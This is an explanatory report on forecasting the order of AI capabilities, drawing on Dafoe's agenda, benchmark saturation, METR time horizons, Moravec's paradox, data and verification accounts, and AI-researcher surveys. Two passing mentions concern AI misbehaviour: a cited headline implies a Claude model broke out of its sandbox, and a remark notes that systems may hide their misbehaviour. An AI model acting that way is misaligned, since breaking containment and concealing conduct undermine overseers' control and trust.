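# Forecasting the path of advanced AI: which capabilities arrive first and how development can be charted

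## What does it mean to chart the path of AI, and why does the order matter?

Forecasting the path of artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting which tasks AI systems will be able to perform, in what order and how soon. Researchers do this by surveying experts, extrapolating trends in computing power and test scores, and modelling how AI research progresses. The order matters in practice because, for example, a government that expects AI to be able to find software flaws before it can repair them will prepare differently from one that expects the reverse.

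In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) imagines a leading AI laboratory that believes it could, with a big push, reach superhuman ability in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. The domains might include cyber-operations, persuasion, lie detection or AI research itself, but the laboratory does not know the details. Dafoe asks which transformative capabilities will come first, and whether they will emerge in sequence or many at once. He defines transformative AI as AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. The question of sequence comes first in the agenda's technical part, because studying sequences would be largely wasted effort if everything important arrived at once.

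### Dates, orders, dependencies and rates

A capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do to a stated standard, at a stated cost and reliability. A milestone is a capability defined precisely enough that people can agree on when a system reached it. Forecasts about milestones come in four forms, which people often run together:

- A date: a system will reach milestone B by 2030.
- An order: A will come before B.
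- A dependency: B cannot come before A, because B requires A. This is a stronger claim than an order, since A may come first merely because more people worked on it.
- A rate: some measured quantity doubles every so many months. A quantity that doubles every seven months will be 32 times as large after 35 months, but turning that into a date for B requires knowing how much of it B needs.

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts research on the technical future of AI into work on forms, pathways, timelines and trajectories (whether progress will be sudden or continuous). The order in which capabilities arrive is relevant to all four.

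The board game Go shows how a forecast can get the order right and the date badly wrong. Programmers had long regarded Go as the hardest of the classic games for a computer. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* explains that a chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200, and that counting the pieces, a good guide to who is winning at chess, is little help in Go. The order was right, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did not beat the Go master Lee Sedol until 2016. But in 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut had told The New York Times that Go might take a hundred years, maybe longer. It took 19 years. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut wrote to the same reporter, whose 2016 article also ran in the Deccan Herald. The president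 of the British Go Association was closer but still wrong, saying in early 2016 that he had expected to wait another five to ten years.

The reporter also claimed in 1997 that playing decent Go would depend on the intuitive pattern recognition that marks human intelligence, so a computer champion would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The claim about pattern recognition held up. Fast search alone was not enough, and AlphaGo's makers had to add neural networks that learned patterns from millions of human moves and from games of self-play. But the wider inference failed, because AlphaGo could not transfer its skill even to similar games with different rules, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out after the match.

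Dafoe's agenda has a formal test for this kind of mistake. Let E be the important event and Y the milestone meant to signal it. Y is a good indicator if P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) are both close to 1, meaning that the milestone occurs if the event is near and doesn't occur otherwise. Go failed the second condition. Dafoe also wanted milestones that outsiders can check without dispute and that have a moderate chance of happening soon, because people learn little when a milestone with a 1% chance doesn't occur.

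Even a well-defined milestone can have several dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is integrated into widely used products and when it measurably affects labour markets or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first date. Two forecasters who expect the same course of events can therefore name different years because they are dating different stages. The first date matters most for safety, since a dangerous capability can do harm well before most people have access to it.

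### How developers train and measure models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its neural network to reduce errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a broad but unrefined base model. Post-training then shapes the model for use. One important method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes more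 computation per answer. The resulting "reasoning systems" improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute adjusts this number for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁶ operations of effective compute, measured relative to the old method.

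A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. It is saturated when the best systems score too near the top to tell apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. If the best model scores 95% on a test of 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.91 when the fifth-best scores 94%, and about 0.003 when it scores 85%. The formula deliberately treats the 10,000 questions as if they were 100, so that huge tests do not appear more precise than they are. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed saturation, and older ones did so more often. This makes AI's path harder to chart, because a benchmark tends to stop distinguishing the best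 systems just when the next capability is due. Leading scores can also bunch together far below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a new training method may then spread them out again.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) reported a time horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% success for the most advanced model when they wrote.

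### One after another, or many at once?

Dafoe listed several mechanisms that could bring many capabilities at the same time. The simplest is that many tasks may depend on one underlying ability, so building it would make all of them possible. Deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on examples, is the precedent. It made advances possible in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing, which had looked like separate problems.

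Recent test scores give this idea partial support. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks across 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting of reasoning effort). A single statistical component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. Some of this pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points. Several factors also predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one factor did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

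Smaller datasets suggest the same conclusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explains 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. Yet it finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, though that figure may be based on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, acknowledges that one number can't capture everything. It cites an analysis that found a second component, in which strong coding goes with weak vision and mathematics. This profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

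Even if there were only one underlying ability, capabilities could still arrive one by one. Suppose the ability rises steadily, and task A needs a level of 3, task B a level of 5 and task C a level of 9. The same models will lead on all three tasks, but models will still become able to do A first, then B, then C, perhaps years apart. The three capabilities would arrive together only if the thresholds were close together or the ability jumped.

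Complements are one source of jumps in progress. These are inputs that achieve little without each other. Designs for powered flight, for example, seem to have achieved little until the internal-combustion engine was good enough. Dafoe expressed the idea as progress = min(X, Y, Z), where the scarcest input sets the level. Suppose X is algorithms, Y is data and Z is compute. If X = 0, Y = 1 and Z = 1, algorithms are the bottleneck, and raising X to 1 makes progress jump from 0 to 1. If X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1, the idle compute is an overhang, which is an input that is already plentiful but can't be put to use until its complements improve. A breakthrough in algorithms alone would then change nothing, because the lack of data would still keep progress at 0.

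The size of a jump depends on the next bottleneck. With X = 1, Y = 6 and Z = 9, progress stands at 1. An algorithmic breakthrough that raises X to 10 raises progress only to 6, because data becomes the bottleneck, leaving some compute idle. An observer who watched only the output would have seen no change while data and compute were building up, and then a sixfold leap. If a dozen capabilities were all limited by the same X, they would all leap together, each to the level that its other inputs allow. Taking the minimum is an extreme case, however, because it assumes that no input can replace another. Developers can sometimes substitute one for another, for instance by using compute to generate artificial training data, and to that extent progress is smoother.

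Dafoe gave real examples of bottlenecks being removed, such as sudden gains on a task once somebody supplied a large training dataset for it. Overhangs might include hardware that developers could use for a new algorithm, simple but undiscovered algorithmic improvements, or digitised textbooks that no system has yet processed. Capabilities can also complement each other. Better language understanding makes it easier to assemble datasets from the internet, those datasets help systems transfer skills between domains, and better transfer further improves language understanding.

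The most drastic mechanism is AI that improves AI research. If each gain in capability leads to a larger one, the result is an intelligence explosion, which researchers have since tried to quantify with models of self-reinforcing research. Dafoe added two mundane routes. One is a radical increase in investment. The other is that running a system takes much less computing power than creating it, so the hardware used for one training run could operate thousands of copies as soon as the run ends.

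Progress in AI, however, has tended to be like progress in other technologies: gradual, piecemeal, uneven and spread over many places. If that continues, some transformative capabilities will come long before others. Dafoe counted the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace among those who had argued against expecting rapid, general and localised progress. He put Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of superhuman AI, on the other side. In 2018, game-playing programs were vastly superhuman at some games and hopeless at others. Much broader systems are still uneven, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged". Models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while AI still could not do basic housework through a robot.

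The disagreement is largely about whether general reasoning is a single ability. Many thinkers suspect that it has a core faculty, and that a machine with even a four-year-old child's level of it could use its superhuman memory and speed to learn new domains quickly. Dafoe noted that this concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is useful for strategy only to the extent that its component abilities arrive together, arrive early in the sequence and have transformative effects. There might instead be several kinds of reasoning, with machines far ahead of humans in some and behind in others. AGI might also be much harder to build than AI for surveillance, hacking or invention, and the world would then have to cope with those first.

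### Why the order matters

Dafoe called a technology defence-biased if, for a given goal, attacking takes relatively more resources than defending. The order in which AI capabilities arrive can temporarily shift that balance. If AI that repairs software matures first, defenders can fix flaws before attackers have an easy way to find them. If AI that finds flaws matures first, attackers can find them easily for a period while defenders are still slow to fix them.

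AI that finds software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters, as Chan and colleagues observe, whether defenders can use it before harmful uses spread. In one competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that attack and defence may draw on different kinds of performance, so one model may be better at finding vulnerabilities and another at writing patches or detecting intrusions. A single score for "cyber ability" would therefore hide whether AI became good at attack or defence first.

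Dafoe's starkest contrast is between AI that makes people wiser and AI that enables a decisive cyber first strike. Advisory systems might mediate disputes, find gains from cooperation or help monitor agreements. A first-strike weapon gives an advantage to whoever attacks first, and even the prospect of one could tempt a great power into preventive war. If the advisory systems came first, governments would hopefully have better judgement by the time they faced the weapon.

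Chan and colleagues extend the argument to biological and other weapons of mass destruction. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons development, AI that predicts when and how malicious actors might strike would strengthen defences at any given level of weapons capability. They are less hopeful about safety research, which automation may speed up less because progress in safety is harder to measure than gains in capability, especially if systems hide their misbehaviour. They add that disaster need not follow if offensive capabilities arrive first, since some scholars credit nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace, though others dispute this.

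Capabilities can also arrive in a good order but too quickly for the order to help. People and institutions take years to understand a technology and respond to it, and that time may not shrink as AI development accelerates. Suppose a defensive tool arrives 24 months before the attack it counters, and hospitals and power companies need 18 months to adopt it. If development runs twice as fast, the lead falls to 12 months, and the attack arrives six months before they are ready.

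## In what order have AI capabilities arrived so far, and why?

AI mastered chess in the 1990s, image recognition in the 2010s and fluent prose around 2020. In 2026 it began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, while the best models still fell short of an employee's standard on ordinary office work. The table gives approximate dates for early convincing demonstrations, which usually came well before wide use.

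| Date | Capability | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beat the world champion |
| 2012–2015 | Image recognition | Neural networks cut errors sharply in 2012 and matched a human's score on ImageNet, a test of labelled photographs, in 2015 |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| 2016 | Translation | Google began moving its translation service to neural networks, with output good enough for everyday use |
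| 2020 | Driving, in limited areas | Waymo opened rides without a human driver to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona |
| 2020–2022 | Fluent text | GPT-3 wrote passable short articles in 2020, and ChatGPT reached the public in 2022 |
| July 2025 | Competition mathematics | Models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Early 2026 | Long coding tasks | Models did months of human work on software that tests could check |
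| 2026 | Research mathematics | Models settled open problems that were decades old |
| Partial by November 2026 | Freelance projects | The best model matched a paid professional on 41.3% of projects |
| Partial by November 2026 | Physical work | A general-purpose model scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot |

The order depends partly on the standard set for each capability. AlphaGo had to beat one of the best players in the world, but translation only had to be useful. If translation had to match a professional's work, it would appear years later in the table. Driving would also appear later if the car had to go anywhere a person can drive. The table is therefore a better guide to the broad order, such as games before essays and essays before research, than to the order of neighbouring rows.

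### The contrasts of 2026

The mathematical results came quickly. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, but as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed grows manageably for the determinant and unmanageably for the permanent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came the same month. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that gave a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

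OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level math problems. Physics has fewer such results so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two open problems that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved. For one of them, the model worked largely on its own to finish a calculation about black holes that physicists had found too laborious to complete in 2003.

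The fastest change was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and then win in few moves (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% on the standard setup. It reached 100% only on the adapted one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

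The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored just 7.8% on the standard setup because it lost its reasoning after every move. The date when AI counts as able to do ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on which setup is used.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that machines, even when they won, would need far more trial and error than people. ARC Prize also warned that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

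The Remote Labor Index tests AI on less tidy work, using real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index came out in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table gives 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, so a model that could solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems still failed about four in five freelance projects.

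Office work shows a similar gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest overall benchmark scores, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

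Physical work is the furthest behind. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% in Anthropic's own tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the company's description of real robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube under the model's control. Those tasks are short, whereas a household robot has to cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects for hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged early in the year that AI could not yet do basic housework.

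In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that driverless cars and trucks are already on the road, and describes the cars as much safer than human drivers. But Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and driving has been one of the slowest capabilities to go from a working prototype to an ordinary service.

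### How far apart the domains are

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to put such gaps on a single scale. It had found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends elsewhere. The researchers took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and fitted a curve on which an AI's odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, they assumed that each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.8. On that assumption, an AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

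Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions clustered together, ranging from 50 minutes to 200 or more and doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows by about half in a year, compared with eightfold for one that doubles every four months.

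If two domains improve at the same rate, the lagging one reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the other. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling. METR judged computer use to be about that far behind, and later scores fit that estimate. Epoch AI had reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best AI completed a little over 40%. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of a newer version, so the two AI scores aren't strictly comparable.

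METR's estimates are noisy, and OSWorld was the only benchmark for its kind of task. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, so developers can train on similar ones, and METR expects most real work to be harder for AI. Length is not always a good measure of difficulty either. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short clips, so a time horizon means little for that kind of task. METR's later guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will span several orders of magnitude.

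### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation for this unevenness comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made people so good at both that they don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it and find it hard.

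Erdil (2024) turns this into a more careful argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Storing the brain's connections, of which there are about 100 trillion, would take 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and holds less than a gigabyte. Genes therefore can't specify the connections, so a person has to learn them. Evolution can instead improve the brain's layout and its methods of learning.

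Erdil then estimates how much computing that learning takes. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, it performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the billion seconds before a person turns 30. Leading AI models already used more computation than that, and far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. Erdil expects better algorithms mainly for skills that are old and strongly affected survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species is bad at it.

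He also suggests that a wide gap between typical and outstanding people marks a skill that evolution has hardly improved, because strong selection leaves nearly everyone about equally good. The best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as ordinary ones, while nobody is ten times as good at walking, so AI should automate mathematics before walking.

In December 2024 Erdil listed software engineering, digital art, abstract work in mathematics and science, and parts of senior management as likely early AI capabilities. He expected the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics to come later. Developments since then have matched his predictions for mathematics, software and manual work.

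Image recognition fits Moravec's account badly. Vision is among the oldest and most valuable skills, yet neural networks matched people at labelling photographs in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory and years before AI wrote fluent prose. Narayanan points out that researchers had most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, and mainly lacked the graphics chips to run them. Still, labelling photographs is a small part of seeing. In METR's comparison, models had far shorter horizons when they had to work by looking at a screen, which suggests that the rest is harder. Moravec's account also doesn't explain why AI has improved faster at writing code than at writing essays, since evolution prepared people for neither.

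Narayanan mainly objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. A hypothetical sample of 400 tasks might include 100 that are easy for both people and AI, 100 that are hard for both, 100 that are easy only for people and 100 that are easy only for AI. In this sample, how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Without those 200 tasks, every task that is hard for one is easy for the other, so the paradox appears to be a general rule.

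This is a strong objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's version, which predicts from a skill's evolutionary history. Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that machines can master without common sense. In early 2026 he considered expert reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research still very much unsolved. The year's proofs don't refute him, because mathematics has fixed rules. The results in theoretical physics are harder to reconcile with his view, though those problems were also well defined.

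### The supply of training data

Another explanation is that AI first learns the skills for which it has the most examples. The internet supplied text for language models, labelled photographs made the breakthrough in image recognition possible, and programmers had published huge amounts of code. AlphaGo produced its own data by playing against itself. Robots have no comparable supply of data on touch and grip, such as how to hold a wet plate, and few people record every click they make at work, which would help explain why physical work and computer use lagged.

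The availability of training data explains much of the order in which capabilities arrived up to about 2022, and less of it since. Nobody had a large stock of frontier mathematical proofs, and Erdil named the lack of good data as the one obstacle to automating research. He thought developers might get around it by paying people to write examples or by having AI generate them. Progress in driving was slow even though Tesla could collect data from a huge number of customers' cars, perhaps because the dangerous moments that matter most are rare even in billions of miles.

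Prose is another awkward case, because AI still struggles with some writing tasks even though no kind of data is more plentiful. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand over parts of his job in February 2026. He asked Claude to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model and to write an article from data he supplied, and it failed at both. He expected AI to have an even chance of succeeding at the website by late 2027 and at the article only about a year later, although he finds writing the article much easier himself.

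ARC-AGI-3 looks like the clearest exception, because its designers made every game new, yet by the autumn models were beating people at these unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that models can automate a field only if they have been exposed to enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. It disliked the phrase "jagged intelligence" because the phrase suggests a general ability with odd gaps, whereas the foundation thought models were still tied to what they had trained on.

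There may be a less impressive reason for that. The foundation suspected that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on vast numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. Its evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours without being told it. If developers also trained on thousands of generated games like those in ARC-AGI-3, they had plenty of data after all, because they could make it themselves. The scores would also be weaker evidence of how well the models would handle unfamiliar tasks.

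If the availability of data determines the order in which capabilities arrive, AI will be late to master tasks that leave few records. These include manual work, decisions that managers make in conversation, and anything that depends on what only a firm's long-standing employees know.

### Ease of checking

Synthetic data is useful only if something can separate good examples from bad ones. A chess program can detect a win, and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof. Narayanan offers this as an alternative to Moravec's account. AI can write millions of legal arguments but can't immediately find out which are good, so legal reasoning may improve slowly for a reason unrelated to biology.

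The best evidence comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay on software engineering (SWE) from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The essay estimates that horizons on easily checked software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, provided that the tasks need few new ideas. Its author had previously expected a factor of about four. As of March 2026, the essay puts the 50% horizon on such tasks between a month and several years, and the horizon at 90% reliability much lower. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it puts horizons at a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. By these estimates, horizons can differ by a factor of 40 to 60 within software alone.

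According to Redwood, checking helps in two ways. Developers can reward correct solutions automatically during training, and the model can later write its own tests, find its mistakes and keep going while it works. The second effect could matter a lot. Suppose that an AI gets 1% of steps wrong and that a single wrong step ruins a project. Its chance of finishing falls to 50% at 69 steps. If it can find and repair 95% of its mistakes, only 0.05% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance doesn't fall to 50% until step 1,386, about 20 times as far. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, though real ones often aren't.

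The author tried this on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On a hard problem in AI research, it made only a few days to just over a week of progress, because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Results later in the year extended this pattern. Anthropic had Fable 5.2 design a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The model also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

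The main problem with explaining the order by how easily results can be checked is that fluent text and translation came early, although no program can determine whether an essay is good. Language models do learn by predicting the next word, which can be checked against the text itself. But if that counts as easy checking, so does any task with enough recorded examples, and the explanation becomes the same as the one based on data.

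Automatic scoring also fails to explain why computer use has lagged behind coding. A program can score OSWorld's tasks just as it can score coding tasks, yet in 2025 time horizons for computer use were many times shorter than for coding. METR cites a finding by OSWorld's creators that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined, which suggests that weak perception and poor tools were holding computer use back.

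On this account, AI will be late to master tasks where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. Redwood found that taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. Physical work may also come late. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but a robot has to fold a real one on each attempt, which is slow and expensive compared with running a program.

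### Where companies spend their effort

The order also depends on what companies choose to work on. In Ho's comparison, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000 and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing, so an AI company has about nine times as much to gain from automating software engineering. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise expects automation to come first where companies can assemble the data, computing power and staff at a profit. Narayanan goes further and argues that Moravec's paradox is really about what AI researchers find worth working on.

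Profit explains better than evolution or data why code is ahead of prose. It doesn't explain games well, since they came first and paid almost nothing, or research mathematics, which employs few people. Prestige may have substituted for profit in both cases, because beating a champion or producing a famous proof is good publicity. Driving is the strongest counterexample. It offered an enormous market, yet companies worked on it for well over a decade while chatbots went from a curiosity to a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

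The other causes also partly determine where effort goes. Companies put money into coding because it pays and because they can see that training on it works. If spending sets the order, AI will reach small or poorly paid occupations last, along with tasks where gathering the data would cost more than the wages saved.

### Tasks on which the explanations disagree

The explanations based on evolution, data and checking all predict that AI will be late to master surgery, so surgery doesn't help to tell them apart. Tasks for which their predictions differ would help. The table applies each explanation to four jobs. "Early" means earlier than most of the work that AI can't yet do to a professional standard.

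| Task | Evolution | Data | Checking | Commercial effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing a legal case | Early | Early, since courts publish many judgments | Late | Early |
| Writing a novel that people want to read | Early | Early | Late | Late |
| Running a large company | Early | Late | Late, since results take years | Early |
| Repairing household plumbing | Late | Late | Late, since each attempt is slow and costly | Early |

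Legal argument is the most useful of these because the difficulty of checking the work is the only reason to expect a delay. If AI matched good barristers soon after it matched good programmers, that would be strong evidence against checking as the main explanation. The freelance results already provide some evidence against that explanation, since the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months even though evaluators have to judge a video or an architectural design by eye.

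There is hardly any evidence about how well AI performs in some large occupations. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it examined mostly leave out the key skills of both.

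## How well do experts predict which capabilities come next?

Another way to predict the order is to ask AI researchers, as large surveys did in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023. Some of those forecasts are now old enough to score. The respondents predicted the order of purely mental tasks fairly well, but the dates they gave were too early for robots mastering household chores and decades too late for AI mastering advanced mathematics. Their dates also depended heavily on how the question was worded.

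### How the surveys work

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. Each respondent forecast a random few of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, so some milestones had only about two dozen forecasts. A separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), reported the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added four publication venues and seven milestones, and collected around 250 estimates for each milestone.

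| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that AI can do all tasks | Even chance that AI can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (easier definition) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

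The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers. Finally, they averaged everyone's curves year by year. If three people's curves are at 20%, 40% and 90% in 2035, the average is 50%, so 2035 becomes the group's forecast.

Both steps involve choices. A curve with only two adjustable numbers often can't pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Using curves that pass through every point changes the group's forecast very little, but the choice of average matters more. In the example above, using the median of 40% instead of the mean would push the forecast past 2035.

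The average forecast can also be far from what most respondents believe. Adamczewski plotted how likely respondents thought it was that AI could do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, with few people near the average.

The respondents may not be typical of AI researchers either. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 replied, and people in industry were less likely to reply than academics. Forecasts also varied with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected AI to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

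### How wording changes the answers

The largest discrepancy is between the last two columns of the table. Experts were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. It should not be much later, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

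Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupations question produced later dates than the tasks question. Before answering the occupations question, people forecast when four specific jobs would be automated and named one they expected to be among the last, which may have made them think of obstacles. Only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have taken the occupations question to be about when employers would adopt AI, despite an instruction not to. Adamczewski found that people who cite the survey mention the earlier date far more often, so the survey is known for predicting faster automation than its full results support. His own analysis combines both questions and uses medians, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

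Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, those asked for years expected AI to be able to do all tasks in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities expected it in 34. Their raw answers about occupations differed more. The typical respondent asked for years put a 50% chance 70 years away, which suggests a sizeable chance within 50 years, but the typical respondent asked for probabilities put the chance within 50 years at 10%.

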